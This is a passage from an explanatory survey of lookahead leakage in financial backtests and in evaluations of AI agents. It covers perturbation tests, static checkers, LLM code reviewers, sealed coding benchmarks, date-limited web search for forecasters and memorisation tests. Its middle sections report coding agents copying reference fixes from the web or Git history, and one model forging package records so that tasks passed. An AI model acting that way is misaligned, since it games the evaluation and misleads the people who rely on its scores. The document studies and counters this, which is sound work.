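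The same subtraction works for a language model used in a backtest. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) describes models trained on company conference calls, each with a different cutoff year. The paper's "look-ahead premium" is the change in a score when a later model replaces the one that would have been available at the time.

### Changing the future and running again

To compute a Leakage Gain, the analyst has to know which rule to break. A perturbation test can find a leak without that knowledge, as long as the analyst can rerun the strategy:

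1. Choose a decision date, run the strategy and record its decision.
2. Copy the data. Leave everything available by that date untouched and alter everything later.
3. Rerun the strategy with the same settings and the same random numbers.
4. Compare the decisions. If they differ, the strategy used the future.
5. Repeat with other dates and other alterations.

Suppose a share closes at 100 on Monday, 102 on Tuesday, 104 on Wednesday and 109 on Thursday. After Wednesday's close, a strategy buys the share if its price is below its three-day average. That average is 102 if it is trailing (Monday to Wednesday) and 105 if it is centred (Tuesday to Thursday). The next table shows what happens when the analyst alters Thursday's price.

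| Thursday's price | Trailing average | Decision | Centred average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109 (original) | 102 | Don't buy | 105 | Buy |
| 97 | 102 | Don't buy | 101 | Don't buy |
| 108 | 102 | Don't buy | 104.7 | Buy |

The trailing version gives the same decision every time. Changing Thursday's price to 97 reverses the centred version's decision and exposes the leak. Changing it to 108 does neither, because the average stays above 104. An analyst who tried only 108 would miss the leak by comparing decisions but catch it by comparing averages. It's therefore better to compare intermediate results as well as decisions, and to make large alterations.

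*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) applies this test to trading formulas written by a language model. It generates random prices, alters every row after a chosen date, and requires the formula's output up to that date to stay identical. It then cuts the data off at several dates and checks that the earlier results still match those from the full data. These checks can catch errors that are hard to see in the code. For example, if a formula on day 50 looks up the price from 200 days earlier, it requests position −150. The numerical library NumPy counts negative positions backwards from the end of the data, so it returns a future price without reporting an error.

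Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on their ridge model for 2024. Altering later prices changed the scores of the version that looked three days ahead but not those of the clean version. The version that trades at the market open has a leak from the same day, so they instead replaced that day's high, low, close and volume with values known at the open. Its Sharpe ratio in the US fell by 35.35. A test that alters data only from the following day onward misses this leak, so the cutoff has to be the moment of the trade.

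The choice of dates matters just as much. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) planted four leaks in the harness of agents that trade shares, then tested them with a ready-made check that alters the data after each of three dates, placed 30%, 55% and 80% of the way through the period. In the 2026 data, the check missed three of the four leaks, including one that put each share's return for the next trading day directly into the agent's prompt.

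The check missed that leak because it assumed a decision every day, while the agents traded only every fifth day. A leak that reaches one day ahead changes a decision only if the altered data begin the day after that decision. None of the three cutoffs fell on a decision day in 2026, so the altered returns never reached a prompt. The check caught only the leak that dated headlines three days early, because that leak reached further ahead. The researchers then moved each cutoff to the nearest decision day. This required no new calls to the language model, because the check replays the model's recorded replies.

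### What a passed test cannot prove

A perturbation test compares a few pairs of runs. Fonseca turns the same idea into a definition that covers all of them. Take any decision date *t* and any two sets of data, *I* and *I*′, that agree on everything available by *t*. A backtest is free of lookahead if

decision at *t* with *I* = decision at *t* with *I*′

for every such date and every such pair. In other words, the same past must lead to the same decision, whatever the future holds. Fonseca takes this from computer security, where a program keeps a secret if changing the secret never changes what the public can see. In a backtest, the future is the secret.

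Under this definition, one pair of runs with different decisions proves a leak. Matching pairs can't prove that a backtest is clean, however many are tested, because others remain untested. Fonseca proves that no method can certify every clean backtest if the programming language is flexible enough.

The proof constructs a backtest that runs one more step of an arbitrary computer program each day. While the program is running, the backtest ignores tomorrow's price. If the program ever stops, the backtest marks tomorrow's price as available today and trades on it. The backtest therefore leaks if and only if the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop, so no general method can tell whether an arbitrary backtest leaks. A systematic search through dates and alterations will eventually find a leak if there is one, but it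 will never end if there is none.

This proof depends on a backtest that uses the values of other data to work out when a price became available. Ordinary backtests do not need to do this, because a filing date or closing time comes from the source. Fonseca shows that a program can certify pipelines (the chains of steps that turn data into decisions) if they work out availability using only the sources' dates, fixed delays, and the earliest or latest of a fixed set of dates. Moving averages, combined data sources and point-in-time lookups can all meet this condition.

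The program is a static checker, which examines a pipeline without running it. It gives every intermediate result the latest availability date among its inputs. In the example above, the centred average gets Thursday's date, so the checker rejects it for a decision on Wednesday. Relabelling Thursday's price as Wednesday's doesn't change this, because the checker tracks where each value came from. A lookup of Siemens's accounts "as known on November 15, 2012" gets that date, because it can return only what was public by then.

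Fonseca used 53 pipelines containing 33 planted leaks to compare the checker with two tests that run each pipeline. The two-run test is a perturbation test at sampled dates. The tiling test checks whether results change when the pipeline processes the data in different windows.

| Method | Leaks missed (of 33) | Clean pipelines wrongly rejected (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Static checker | 0 | 15 |
| Two-run test | 18 | 0 |
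| Tiling test | 33 | 0 |

Fonseca designed these cases to be difficult, so the rates do not predict results on ordinary backtests. The checker missed some leaks because they fell between the sampled dates, and others because they needed a larger alteration to change the decision. The 15 false alarms came from pipelines that read a future value but cancelled or ignored it, for example by subtracting it from itself. The checker doesn't analyze the calculations, so it can't detect that such a value has no effect.

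On market data, the checker accepted all four clean pipelines and rejected all five leaking ones. A separate two-run test confirmed four of those leaks but missed one in weekly data because none of the dates the test sampled exposed the leak.

The guarantee applies only to pipelines written in Fonseca's small language or translated into it faithfully, and most analysts write ordinary Python. The checker also does not verify the dates it receives. If a database dates Siemens's restated figure September 30, 2012, the checker will accept it.

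*Adjustment-Anchor Dependence in Formulaic Alpha Languages* (2026) offers another certificate, for formulas whose results do not depend on how data providers later adjust past prices. After a company splits each share in two, providers often halve all its earlier prices to keep the series comparable. A rule that buys shares below $10 then depends on a later split, while a rule based on the ratio of two prices of the same share does not.

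### Asking a language model to read the code

Many backtests cannot be written in a restricted language, but analysts can ask a language model to review their code instead. *BacktestBench* (2026), for example, instructs its reviewing model to check whether the signal for a given day uses later data.

*Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) tested such reviewers on 48 pairs of backtests. Each pair had a clean backtest and a copy with one planted flaw, such as lookahead, the use of only surviving companies, or unrealistic costs. The table shows how the wording of the request affected DeepSeek V4 Flash's code reviews.

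| Request | Flaws caught (of 48) | Clean backtests flagged (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Find any flaws | 35 | 45 |
| The same, with a list of possible flaws | 48 | 10 |
| The same list, with a note that clean backtests are common | 48 | 0 |

With the first request, the model caught all six lookahead flaws, but this means little because it also flagged nearly every clean backtest. It often cited the lines that protected against leaks as evidence of a leak. It caught only one of six cases in which the code used the full sample to prepare its data.

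The best request did not work for every model. With it, GPT-4o mini also caught all 48 flaws but wrongly flagged 38 of the 48 clean backtests. At those rates, if one backtest in ten were flawed, only about 12% of its flags would be correct. Telling DeepSeek to act as a skeptical reviewer raised its false alarms from zero to five. The flaws were artificial and each review was a single reply, so the results mainly show that tests of a reviewer should include clean examples.

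Checks built into the backtest avoid some of this guesswork. Chan and Lee's software checks that each input was available by the time of the decision and that each training outcome was available by the time the model was fitted, and it stops the run if a check fails. Like Fonseca's checker, it needs correct dates.

### What the checks would need for an agent

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* applied a perturbation test to agents that received prepared data at fixed times. The finance studies above have not tested the checks on agents that write code or search freely, so extending them to such agents is still a proposal.

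An auditor would first need a list of everything the agent can reach, including every readable file and installed program on the machine. If the list were complete, the auditor could apply Fonseca's rule that the result of a calculation, however complicated, cannot contain information newer than its newest input. If nothing on the list is newer than the base state, no sequence of actions can retrieve a later fix, so the auditor can certify the environment without predicting what the agent will do.

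That argument fails if the agent can reach something that isn't on the list, such as the copy of a hidden test that remained after Luo and colleagues first repaired one task. The model's memory is also an input, and it may contain text written after the base state. Fonseca leaves certifying a model's training cutoff to future work.

The auditor would also need to control the dates. Git records when a developer wrote a change, which can be weeks before the change became public. Somebody may have edited an issue's text after the fix, just as Siemens revised its accounts. Web pages change too, so an agent that needs the web would have to use a saved collection with every version dated. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* cites a similar call for dated, version-controlled collections in finance. Fonseca's checker would reject an agent with unrestricted web access, because nothing limits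 the dates of the pages it can retrieve.

Leakage Gain is the backtest measure that applies most directly to agents. The auditor would start with a sealed run, then open one route to the leaked information while keeping the model, harness, tasks and number of attempts the same. Starting with an open environment and closing one route could mislead the auditor. Suppose an agent passes 40% of tasks without help, and 70% if it can find the fix either in Git or on the web. Opening either route in a sealed environment raises the pass rate by 30 points. Closing one route while the other stays open may not change the pass rate, so the auditor could wrongly conclude that the closed route didn't help the agent.

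In a perturbation test, the auditor would replace the later fix with a different version and see whether the agent's work changes. Because agents are random, two runs in identical environments can produce different code, so the auditor would have to compare how often each result occurs over repeated runs. If a faulty replacement lowered an agent's pass rate from 90% to 20%, about ten runs with each version would usually reveal the drop. If the rate fell from 60% to 40%, the auditor would need nearly 100 runs with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

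The auditor could reduce this burden by giving a variable in the replacement fix a random name that an agent would be very unlikely to invent. A single submission containing that name would be strong evidence of copying. Its absence would prove little, since the agent could have renamed the variable or recalled the original fix from training.

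## How much do agents' scores fall when the leak is closed?

Leakage Gain is an agent's score when it can access the answer minus its score when it can't. Researchers can measure it without identifying lookups in the agent's logs, but the published comparisons often changed other conditions besides access to the answer.

### Cursor's sealed runs

Jain made such a comparison for Cursor, which sells a coding agent and included its own model, Composer 2.5, in the test.

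The study began with a language model auditing 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, run at maximum reasoning effort. The auditor was given the task and the whole trajectory but not whether the run had passed. In 57% of the trajectories, the agent found the accepted change or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's Git history. One agent in the study found a web page that displayed a task's hidden tests next to the reference fix.

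Jain then built a stricter harness. It replaces the project's history with a single snapshot of the base state before the agent starts and restores the history only for grading. It also blocks network access except to a list of package registries, the sites from which projects install the software they depend on.

In this harness, Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus solved about 103 fewer of the 731 tasks. If each score comes from one run per task, that fall is nearly seven standard errors, too large to be explained by chance. The next table gives each model's fall in percentage points, at its highest listed reasoning effort if it has such a setting.

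| Model | Fall on SWE-Bench Pro | Fall on SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 20.7 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.1 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not given | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | under 1 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | not given | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 3.4 |

Jain lists 18 combinations of model and reasoning effort on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, ranks ninth with open access and last in the sealed runs. Cursor is unlikely to have invented a result that reflects so badly on its product. But it has another interest here, since it maintains a benchmark built from private code, the kind Jain recommends.

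Jain concludes that newer models exploit leaks far more than older ones. The three Claude models fit this, but GPT-5.5 lost no more than GPT-5.4. The fall also varied with reasoning effort. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost between 3.8 and 5.2 points at its three lower effort levels, and 8.2 and 9.1 points at the two highest. Agents also tried more lookups when Jain told them to keep working without stopping. A Leakage Gain therefore applies to a model in a particular setup, and a different prompt could shrink or enlarge it.

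### Testing the tasks that changed

Comparing total scores before and after closing the leak doesn't show how many individual results changed. If closing the leak turns 20 passes into failures and 10 failures into passes, the total falls by only 10. Comparing results task by task also allows a more sensitive test, because both runs use the same tasks and differences in task difficulty cancel out.

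*SWE-Bench Pro V2* cites counts of changed results from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark by Zheng, Shang and colleagues (2026). When they blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes.

The usual test for such pairs is McNemar's. It ignores every task with the same result in both runs, since those tasks reveal nothing about the difference. If sealing had no effect, each of the 201 changed tasks would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. Writing *b* for the passes lost and *c* for the passes gained,

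z = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*) = (186 − 15) / √201 ≈ 12.1.

The result is 12 standard deviations from an even split, which would essentially never happen by chance. If the comparison covered all 731 public tasks, the score fell by about 23 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 27.

The test shows that the two runs differ, but not why. Zheng and colleagues closed leaks by blocking a list of websites that host code and hiding leftover test files. They also revised 102 tasks, and it is unclear whether the two runs used the same version of those tasks. Even if the revisions alone turned 102 passes into failures, 84 losses would remain against 15 gains, and z would still be about 7. The revisions could therefore account for much of the fall, but not all of it.

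For comparison, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports how much results vary between sealed runs. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 attempted the same 642 tasks in two different harnesses. It solved 15 tasks only in the first and 21 only in the second, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 41% of the time. With counts this small, calculating exact coin-toss probabilities is safer than using the formula for z. Another model, Kimi K3, solved 6 tasks only in one harness and 17 only in another, which gives a probability of 3%. But the study made nine such comparisons, so one result that unlikely is not very surprising.

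### Looking up an answer without needing it

In Cursor's audit, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, yet its score fell by only 14 points when the leak was closed. The audit figure counts the passes in which the agent looked up the answer, while the drop in score shows how many passes it loses when it can't.

Sealing the leak cut Opus 4.8's score by 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. Successful lookups had made up 63% of its original passes, or about 55% of all tasks, so its score would have fallen to about 32% if it could not have solved any of those tasks by itself. If its other passes were unaffected, it needed the lookup for only about a quarter of the passes in which it used one (14.1/54.9 ≈ 26%).

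*SWE-Bench Pro V2* found a similar share by following individual tasks. An unnamed leading model had copied the reference fix word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of those tasks but failed the other 114, or 32%.

As with Fable 5, an auditor who discarded every pass that involved a lookup would underrate the model, because it could evidently solve many of those tasks without copying.

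The 26% and 32% figures are only approximate measures of need. The maintainers selected the 351 tasks because the model had passed them, so a second run could only keep a pass or lose it, and some passes would have been lost to bad luck even with GitHub open. That effect is probably small, since GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 lost only 1% to 3% of their passes when they switched harnesses in the sealed runs. However, those runs used repaired tasks that both models nearly always solve, and the tasks on which an agent copies may be harder and less predictable.

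Faulty tasks are a bigger problem. The maintainers list 141 of the original 731 tasks as faulty, mainly because the hidden tests check for something the instructions never mention. One task asks for a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. An agent that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample". A skilled programmer could easily fail such a task, while an agent that copied the developers' code would pass. In some of the tasks that agents passed by looking up the answer, they may have needed the lookup only for an arbitrary detail like this one. If so, the fall in scores overstates how much they relied on the leak for real programming.

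### A sealed benchmark with scores near 100%

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* was the maintainers' response to both the leaks and the faulty tasks. Under its "locked protocol", the agent can contact only the server that runs its model. The project's history contains no later fix, and the harness disables web search. The grader applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the environment and runs the hidden tests there.

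Under these conditions, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested, built on Claude Haiku 5.5, solves 87.2%. Current agents can evidently solve nearly all of these tasks without retrieving the published fix during the run.

The earlier scores can still be inflated, even for a capable model, because it may copy answers both on tasks it could have solved alone and on tasks it couldn't. Opus 5 had little room for such inflation. With the network open, it downloaded the task's own project in only 25 of 642 runs, which would have added about 4 points to its score if it had needed every download.

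The new scores also can't be compared directly with the old ones, because the maintainers repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89. The old grader had failed 44 runs because the agent had legitimately edited a file that the hidden tests also changed. Every earlier system had failed 18 of 27 tasks with faulty instructions, and after the repairs all the leading systems solved 15. Opus 4.8 scored 73.0% on the old tasks in Cursor's sealed harness, 26 points below Opus 5's result on the new ones. That difference reflects both a newer model and fairer tasks, and separating the two effects would require running one model on both versions in the same sealed harness.

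Sealing can also replace one kind of unearned pass with another. When agents could not download software that a task required, some built a fake version. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this on three tasks by inventing records for the missing software or editing the stored copies of other packages. These solutions passed when the grader ran in the agent's own environment but failed in the clean copy, because the forged files were not part of the submitted change. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for training coding agents, concludes more generally that securing the starting environment removes known leaks but cannot eliminate shortcuts that come from how an agent chooses to gather information.

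### Web searches with a date limit

Researchers also backtest agents that forecast events such as elections, company results and football matches. They take a question whose outcome is already known, pick a date before the outcome, and limit the agent's web search to pages published by then, which should keep it from finding the answer.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* why limiting a search by date often fails to exclude later information. Publishers update pages without changing the date, and old articles carry new sidebars, comments and advertisements. Search engines also misjudge when a page first appeared. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page dated January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

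Later events can also leak through the ranking of search results, even if every page is correctly dated. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, a year before the pandemic, and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, because the search engine ranks old pages by what matters about Wuhan today.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-limited searches leak answers. They ran these searches on Google and DuckDuckGo for 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and had a language model grade about 39,000 pages from Google and 34,000 from DuckDuckGo. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some leaks are hard to filter out. For a question about whether the US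 and Iran would go to war by 2024, a search limited to 2021 returned a timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025. The timeline mentioned no war, and that omission revealed the answer.

The same study measured how such leaks affect forecasts, using the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions with at least one page that revealed the answer, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with leak-free pages, and 0.108 with only the pages that contained a major leak. El Lahib and colleagues chose questions with a leak and gave the model only the leaking pages, so this shows how much a leak can improve the score. An ordinary search returns those pages among many others and may improve it less.

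A better comparison needs a record of what the search would have returned at the time. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) made such a record by querying four commercial search services every two days while their questions were open. After the events, they repeated the final searches for 60 questions, with and without each service's date limit, and had Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast from the date-limited results.

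| Search results | Questions with the outcome all but stated, no date limit | The same, with date limit | Brier score with date limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exa, after the event | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Tavily, after the event | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Serper, after the event | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |

The same model scored 0.224 with the results that Tavily had returned before the events. The judge also flagged 10% of questions in those results, mostly because of false alarms or facts that were already public. The improvement to 0.137 or 0.080 is the Leakage Gain of searching afterwards, although the comparison with Exa also changes the search service. That change probably matters little, since Gemini did about equally well with live results from Exa and Tavily across the whole set. The difference for Serper was not statistically significant.

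Exa's date limit was nearly useless because it removed results with a later date but kept those without a date, which were 61% of the total. Requiring a date would exclude most pages, since only 37% of all the pages that Tao and colleagues recorded had one. Some of those dates were also wrong.

A score of 0.080 is suspicious in itself, as a Sharpe ratio of 16 would be. Prediction markets, where people bet money on the same kind of question, scored 0.176 on the full set of 144 settled questions, and no model beat them using evidence recorded in advance.

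The inflation can be even larger with no date limit. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five models 61 settled questions, first with the open web and then with a filter that used language models to remove later information. Scores fell by 25 to 37 points on a scale of 100. One question was about the highest price of Apple's shares on a day in January 2026. With the open web, GPT-5.4 gave the exact figure, 249.41, in all three runs. With the filter, it answered 250.90, 250.92 and 252.40.

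Even on the open web, most of the models scored only between 60 and 69. Some pages had disappeared since the event, some searches missed the right page, and sometimes an agent found the answer but misread or distrusted it. An agent can therefore fail even when a leaked answer is available, so how far its score falls when the leak is closed also depends on how well it searches.

### What else changes with the leak

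Closing a route usually removes legitimate help too. A programmer fixing an open bug can read documentation and install software, but an agent under the locked protocol can do neither over the network. If its score falls, part of the drop may come from missing documentation. Cursor's harness reduces this problem by allowing access to package registries. But registries also distribute later releases of some projects, and those may contain the fix, so this exception could leave a leak open.

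Filters for forecasting agents face the same trade-off between missing leaks and blocking legitimate pages. Chai and colleagues measured it on samples from one run. Among web pages the agent opened, their filter blocked all 41 that contained a leak, along with 14 legitimate ones. Among search results, it missed 2 of 26 leaks. They prefer to block too much because an agent can usually find the same background elsewhere, whereas a single missed leak makes forecasting unnecessary.

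Their filter also receives the correct answer, which can bias what it removes. For example, it blocked a *Variety* article published two days before the Oscar nominations because the article correctly predicted that the film *Bugonia* would be nominated for Best Picture. Removing correct predictions and leaving wrong ones makes forecasting harder than it was at the time.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, avoid this with a reviewer that sees neither the question nor the answer and judges only whether a page's text was public by the chosen date. It withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages. To check for remaining leaks, they tested agents on an archive of news and Wikipedia pages captured before that date. All eight models did slightly better with the screened web than with the archive, by 0.3 to 1.5 points on a scale where always forecasting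 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

Wang and colleagues plausibly infer that the screened web leaks little, but their comparison cannot fully separate leaks from useful evidence. Adding the web to the archive helped most on questions about technology, health and culture, and they attribute this to company and industry pages that a news archive lacks. A few missed leaks about product launches or film openings could produce the same pattern. The agreement among all eight models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the models answered the same questions and could have benefited from the same pages.

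A dated copy of the web could preserve more of the legitimate help for coding agents. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) lets agents on long engineering tasks search a snapshot from October 1, 2026, and blocks all other network access. Its tasks are new and have no published solutions to hide. For an old bug, the snapshot would have to predate the fix. Cole and colleagues also warn that a snapshot does not control how the search ranks its pages.

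Even if a filter misses few leaks, an agent that reads many search results may still see one. *OracleProto* (2026), another framework for testing forecasters, found later facts in 137 (1.4%) of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter. If these leaks were spread evenly, an agent that read 100 filtered results would see at least one about 75% of the time. But they probably cluster on certain questions, and many later facts do not reveal the answer.

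A leak that stays open in both runs is harder to detect, because subtracting one score from the other cancels its effect. The wording of a forecasting question can contain such a leak, which no search filter would remove. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. An agent that knows it is being tested in 2025, and that all the questions have been settled, can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another.

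Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a point in Cursor's sealed runs, but the sealed score may still overstate its ability. If the model memorized some of the published fixes during training, that would raise both scores and leave the difference near zero.

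## How can a remembered answer be told from one that was worked out?

A language model can leak the future into a backtest even if every input has the correct date. A model that finished training in 2024 has learned from text about the events of 2020, so a simulated investor who uses it to trade in a 2020 backtest benefits from hindsight. Checks on the data cannot find this leak because the information is in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. An agent that remembers a published fix has the same advantage in a sealed run.

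Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, had GPT-3.5 rate headlines as good or bad news for a company's shares. They distinguished lookahead bias, in which the model's rating draws on training data about what the shares did next, from a "distraction effect", in which general information about the company interferes with how the model reads the headline. One of their examples is a neutral headline saying that Google will report its third-quarter 2019 results the next day. A model might rate it as bad news because its training data included the poor results, or as good news because the data showed that Google did well that year.

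Under Sarkar and Vafa's (2024) statistical definition, a forecast has lookahead bias if it is correlated with the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted at the time. Benhenda (2026) reports in *Look-Ahead-Bench* that Sarkar and Vafa also showed that models can recognise a company from context without seeing its name.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested recall directly in *The Memorization Problem*. Benhenda reports that in their tests GPT-4o gave S&P 500 closing levels with an error below 1% for dates in its training period, and with far larger errors for later dates. Telling models to respect a historical cutoff did not prevent this recall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that a good forecast cannot demonstrate skill if the model has already seen the outcome, since memory could have produced the same forecast. Failing to extract a memory doesn't rule one out, because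 the model may have memorized more than it reproduces when asked. An auditor therefore has to compare cases in which memory could help with cases in which it could not.

### Lookahead Propensity

The most developed test of this kind comes from *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025; revised June 2026). The test gives a model only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asks whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or, if it doesn't recall that day, "unknown". A leaning towards "up" or "down" has to come from training, because the prompt includes no headline or prices.

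Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word it could write next. Gao and colleagues read off the probabilities of the three permitted answers and define

Lookahead Propensity = *P*(up) + *P*(down).

One example of strong recall involves the photography company Kodak. On July 28, 2020, it announced a government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. When asked about July 29 with no mention of the loan, Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

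Across 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, Llama-3.3-70B's average Lookahead Propensity for the following trading day was 0.41. Individual values were at least 0.95 in about 23% of cases and practically zero in about 42%. The model's training data end in December 2023. In 2024, the average fell below 0.00001, and no value reached 0.0001.

A high value shows that the model commits to an answer, which may still be wrong. To check for recall, Gao and colleagues tested whether *P*(up) − *P*(down) predicted the actual return. It did when Lookahead Propensity was above its median, but not when it was below. The relationship was weak, so many of the confident answers must have been guesses. A rise of one standard deviation in this difference went with a return only 0.13 percentage points higher, or about 3% of the standard deviation of daily returns.

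The collapse in 2024 also has two possible explanations. The model had no data about that year, but it may also have learned to answer "unknown" about any date after its cutoff.

### From recall to contamination

A model can remember an outcome without using it in a forecast. To find out whether it does, Gao and colleagues ask for the forecast separately, with the headline included, and fit the regression

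outcome = *β*₁ × forecast + *β*₂ × LAP + *β*₃ × (forecast × LAP) + error,

where LAP is Lookahead Propensity. The coefficient *β*₃ shows whether the forecast predicts the outcome better when the model claims to remember it. A positive *β*₃ is the sign of contamination.

The reasoning rests on a simple model. Let *m* be the part of the outcome that the text makes predictable and *e* the surprise. Then

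outcome = *m* + *e*, and forecast = *m* + *γLe*,

where *L* is how strongly the model remembers the outcome, measured by LAP, and *γ* is how much of that memory enters the forecast. If *γ* is zero, the forecast is equally informative on remembered and forgotten days, so *β*₃ is zero. If *γ* is positive, remembered days bring some of the surprise into the forecast.

A positive *β*₃ indicates contamination only under certain conditions:

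- LAP must be unrelated to the predictable part of the outcome.
- LAP must also be unrelated to the surprise, and surprises must be equally variable at every level of LAP.
- Memory must enter the forecast only partially, so *γ* is below 1.
- The slope relating outcomes to forecasts must not fall as LAP rises.

The last condition matters because a very strong leak can hide itself. In this model the slope is

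(1 + *ck*) / (1 + *c*²*k*),

where *c* = *γL* and *k* is the variance of the surprise divided by the variance of the predictable part. Suppose the text explains 1% of the variation in returns, so *k* = 99. The slope is 1 with no leak, about 5.5 when *c* is 0.09, and about 2 when *c* is 0.5. When *c* is 1, it returns to 1. A forecast that reproduced every outcome exactly would then have the same slope as an honest one. Gao and colleagues suggest estimating the slope separately in bands of LAP to check for this. Their headline forecasts take only three values (good, neutral or bad), so better recall would mainly make the direction right more often, and the slope would be less likely to fall.

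The condition on surprises is harder to accept. LAP averaged about 0.88 in 2020, when share prices moved violently and newspapers wrote about them constantly. A correct "good news" rating goes with a larger gain on a volatile day than on a quiet one, whether or not the model remembers the outcome. If volatile days also have higher LAP, *β*₃ can be positive without a leak. Gao and colleagues control for differences in average return between companies and between dates, but this does not remove differences in how strongly returns respond to news.

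### Two applications

Gao and colleagues applied the test to forecasts of the next day's return from headlines and forecasts of capital spending two quarters later from company conference calls. The table shows effects in percentage points of return for headlines and percentage points of the ratio of capital spending to assets for calls. The *t*-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 are conventionally significant.

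| | Headlines | Conference calls |
|---|---|---|
| Cases before the cutoff | 91,357 | 106,994 |
| Effect of the forecast alone | 0.209 (*t* = 12.18) | 0.547 (*t* = 16.69) |
| Effect when LAP is zero (*β*₁) | 0.141 (*t* = 7.55) | 0.534 (*t* = 16.31) |
| Interaction (*β*₃) | 0.162 (*t* = 3.64) | 0.512 (*t* = 2.01) |
| *t*-statistic of the interaction after the cutoff | 1.06 | 1.35 |

The effect of a headline rating more than doubles, from 0.141 to 0.303, as LAP rises from zero to one. At the average LAP of 0.41, the interaction contributes about 0.067, or a third of the total effect. For conference calls, the average LAP is only 0.028, so the interaction contributes less than 3%, even though its coefficient is large. These shares are rough, since Gao and colleagues claim only to detect contamination, not to measure it.

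They also repeated the test on data from after the cutoff, where a real memory effect should vanish. Both interactions lost significance, which they take as confirmation. But LAP hardly varied after the cutoff, so the regression could not estimate the interactions precisely. The estimate for headlines was 10,172 with a standard error of nearly 10,000, which is compatible with an interaction of zero, of 0.162 or of several thousand.

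In the conference-call study, the tiny remaining difference between *P*(up) and *P*(down) still predicted capital spending after the cutoff (*t* = 2.98), although the model could not have read about that spending. This regression compared companies within broad industries, while the earlier one compared each company with itself, so general knowledge about which companies invest heavily could explain this. The result also means that a question without context does not always isolate memory of a particular event.

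### Performance before and after the cutoff

A simpler check is whether performance drops when the test period falls after the model's training cutoff. Benhenda had language models manage a portfolio of five large US technology shares from April to September 2021, and again from July to December 2024. Simply holding the shares earned about 25% in each period. The table shows how many percentage points above or below that each strategy earned.

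| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.3 | 4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large, trained to exclude information after January 2020 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| Buying shares that had recently done badly | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The pattern is what lookahead bias would produce, but the evidence is weak. Random trading doesn't use memory, yet its result also fell by 10 points. The test covered only five similar shares and two half-years, so market conditions could explain much of the ordinary models' decline too. DeepSeek's cutoff is also July 2024, so its training data may include part of the later period.

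Gao and colleagues' study of headlines found the opposite. The effect of a one-step change in the rating rose from 0.209 before the cutoff to 0.436 in 2024. The LAP test found signs of lookahead bias in the model that this comparison alone would not show. Returns may have responded more strongly to these headlines in 2024, which would hide any drop caused by the loss of memory.

### Hiding names and dates

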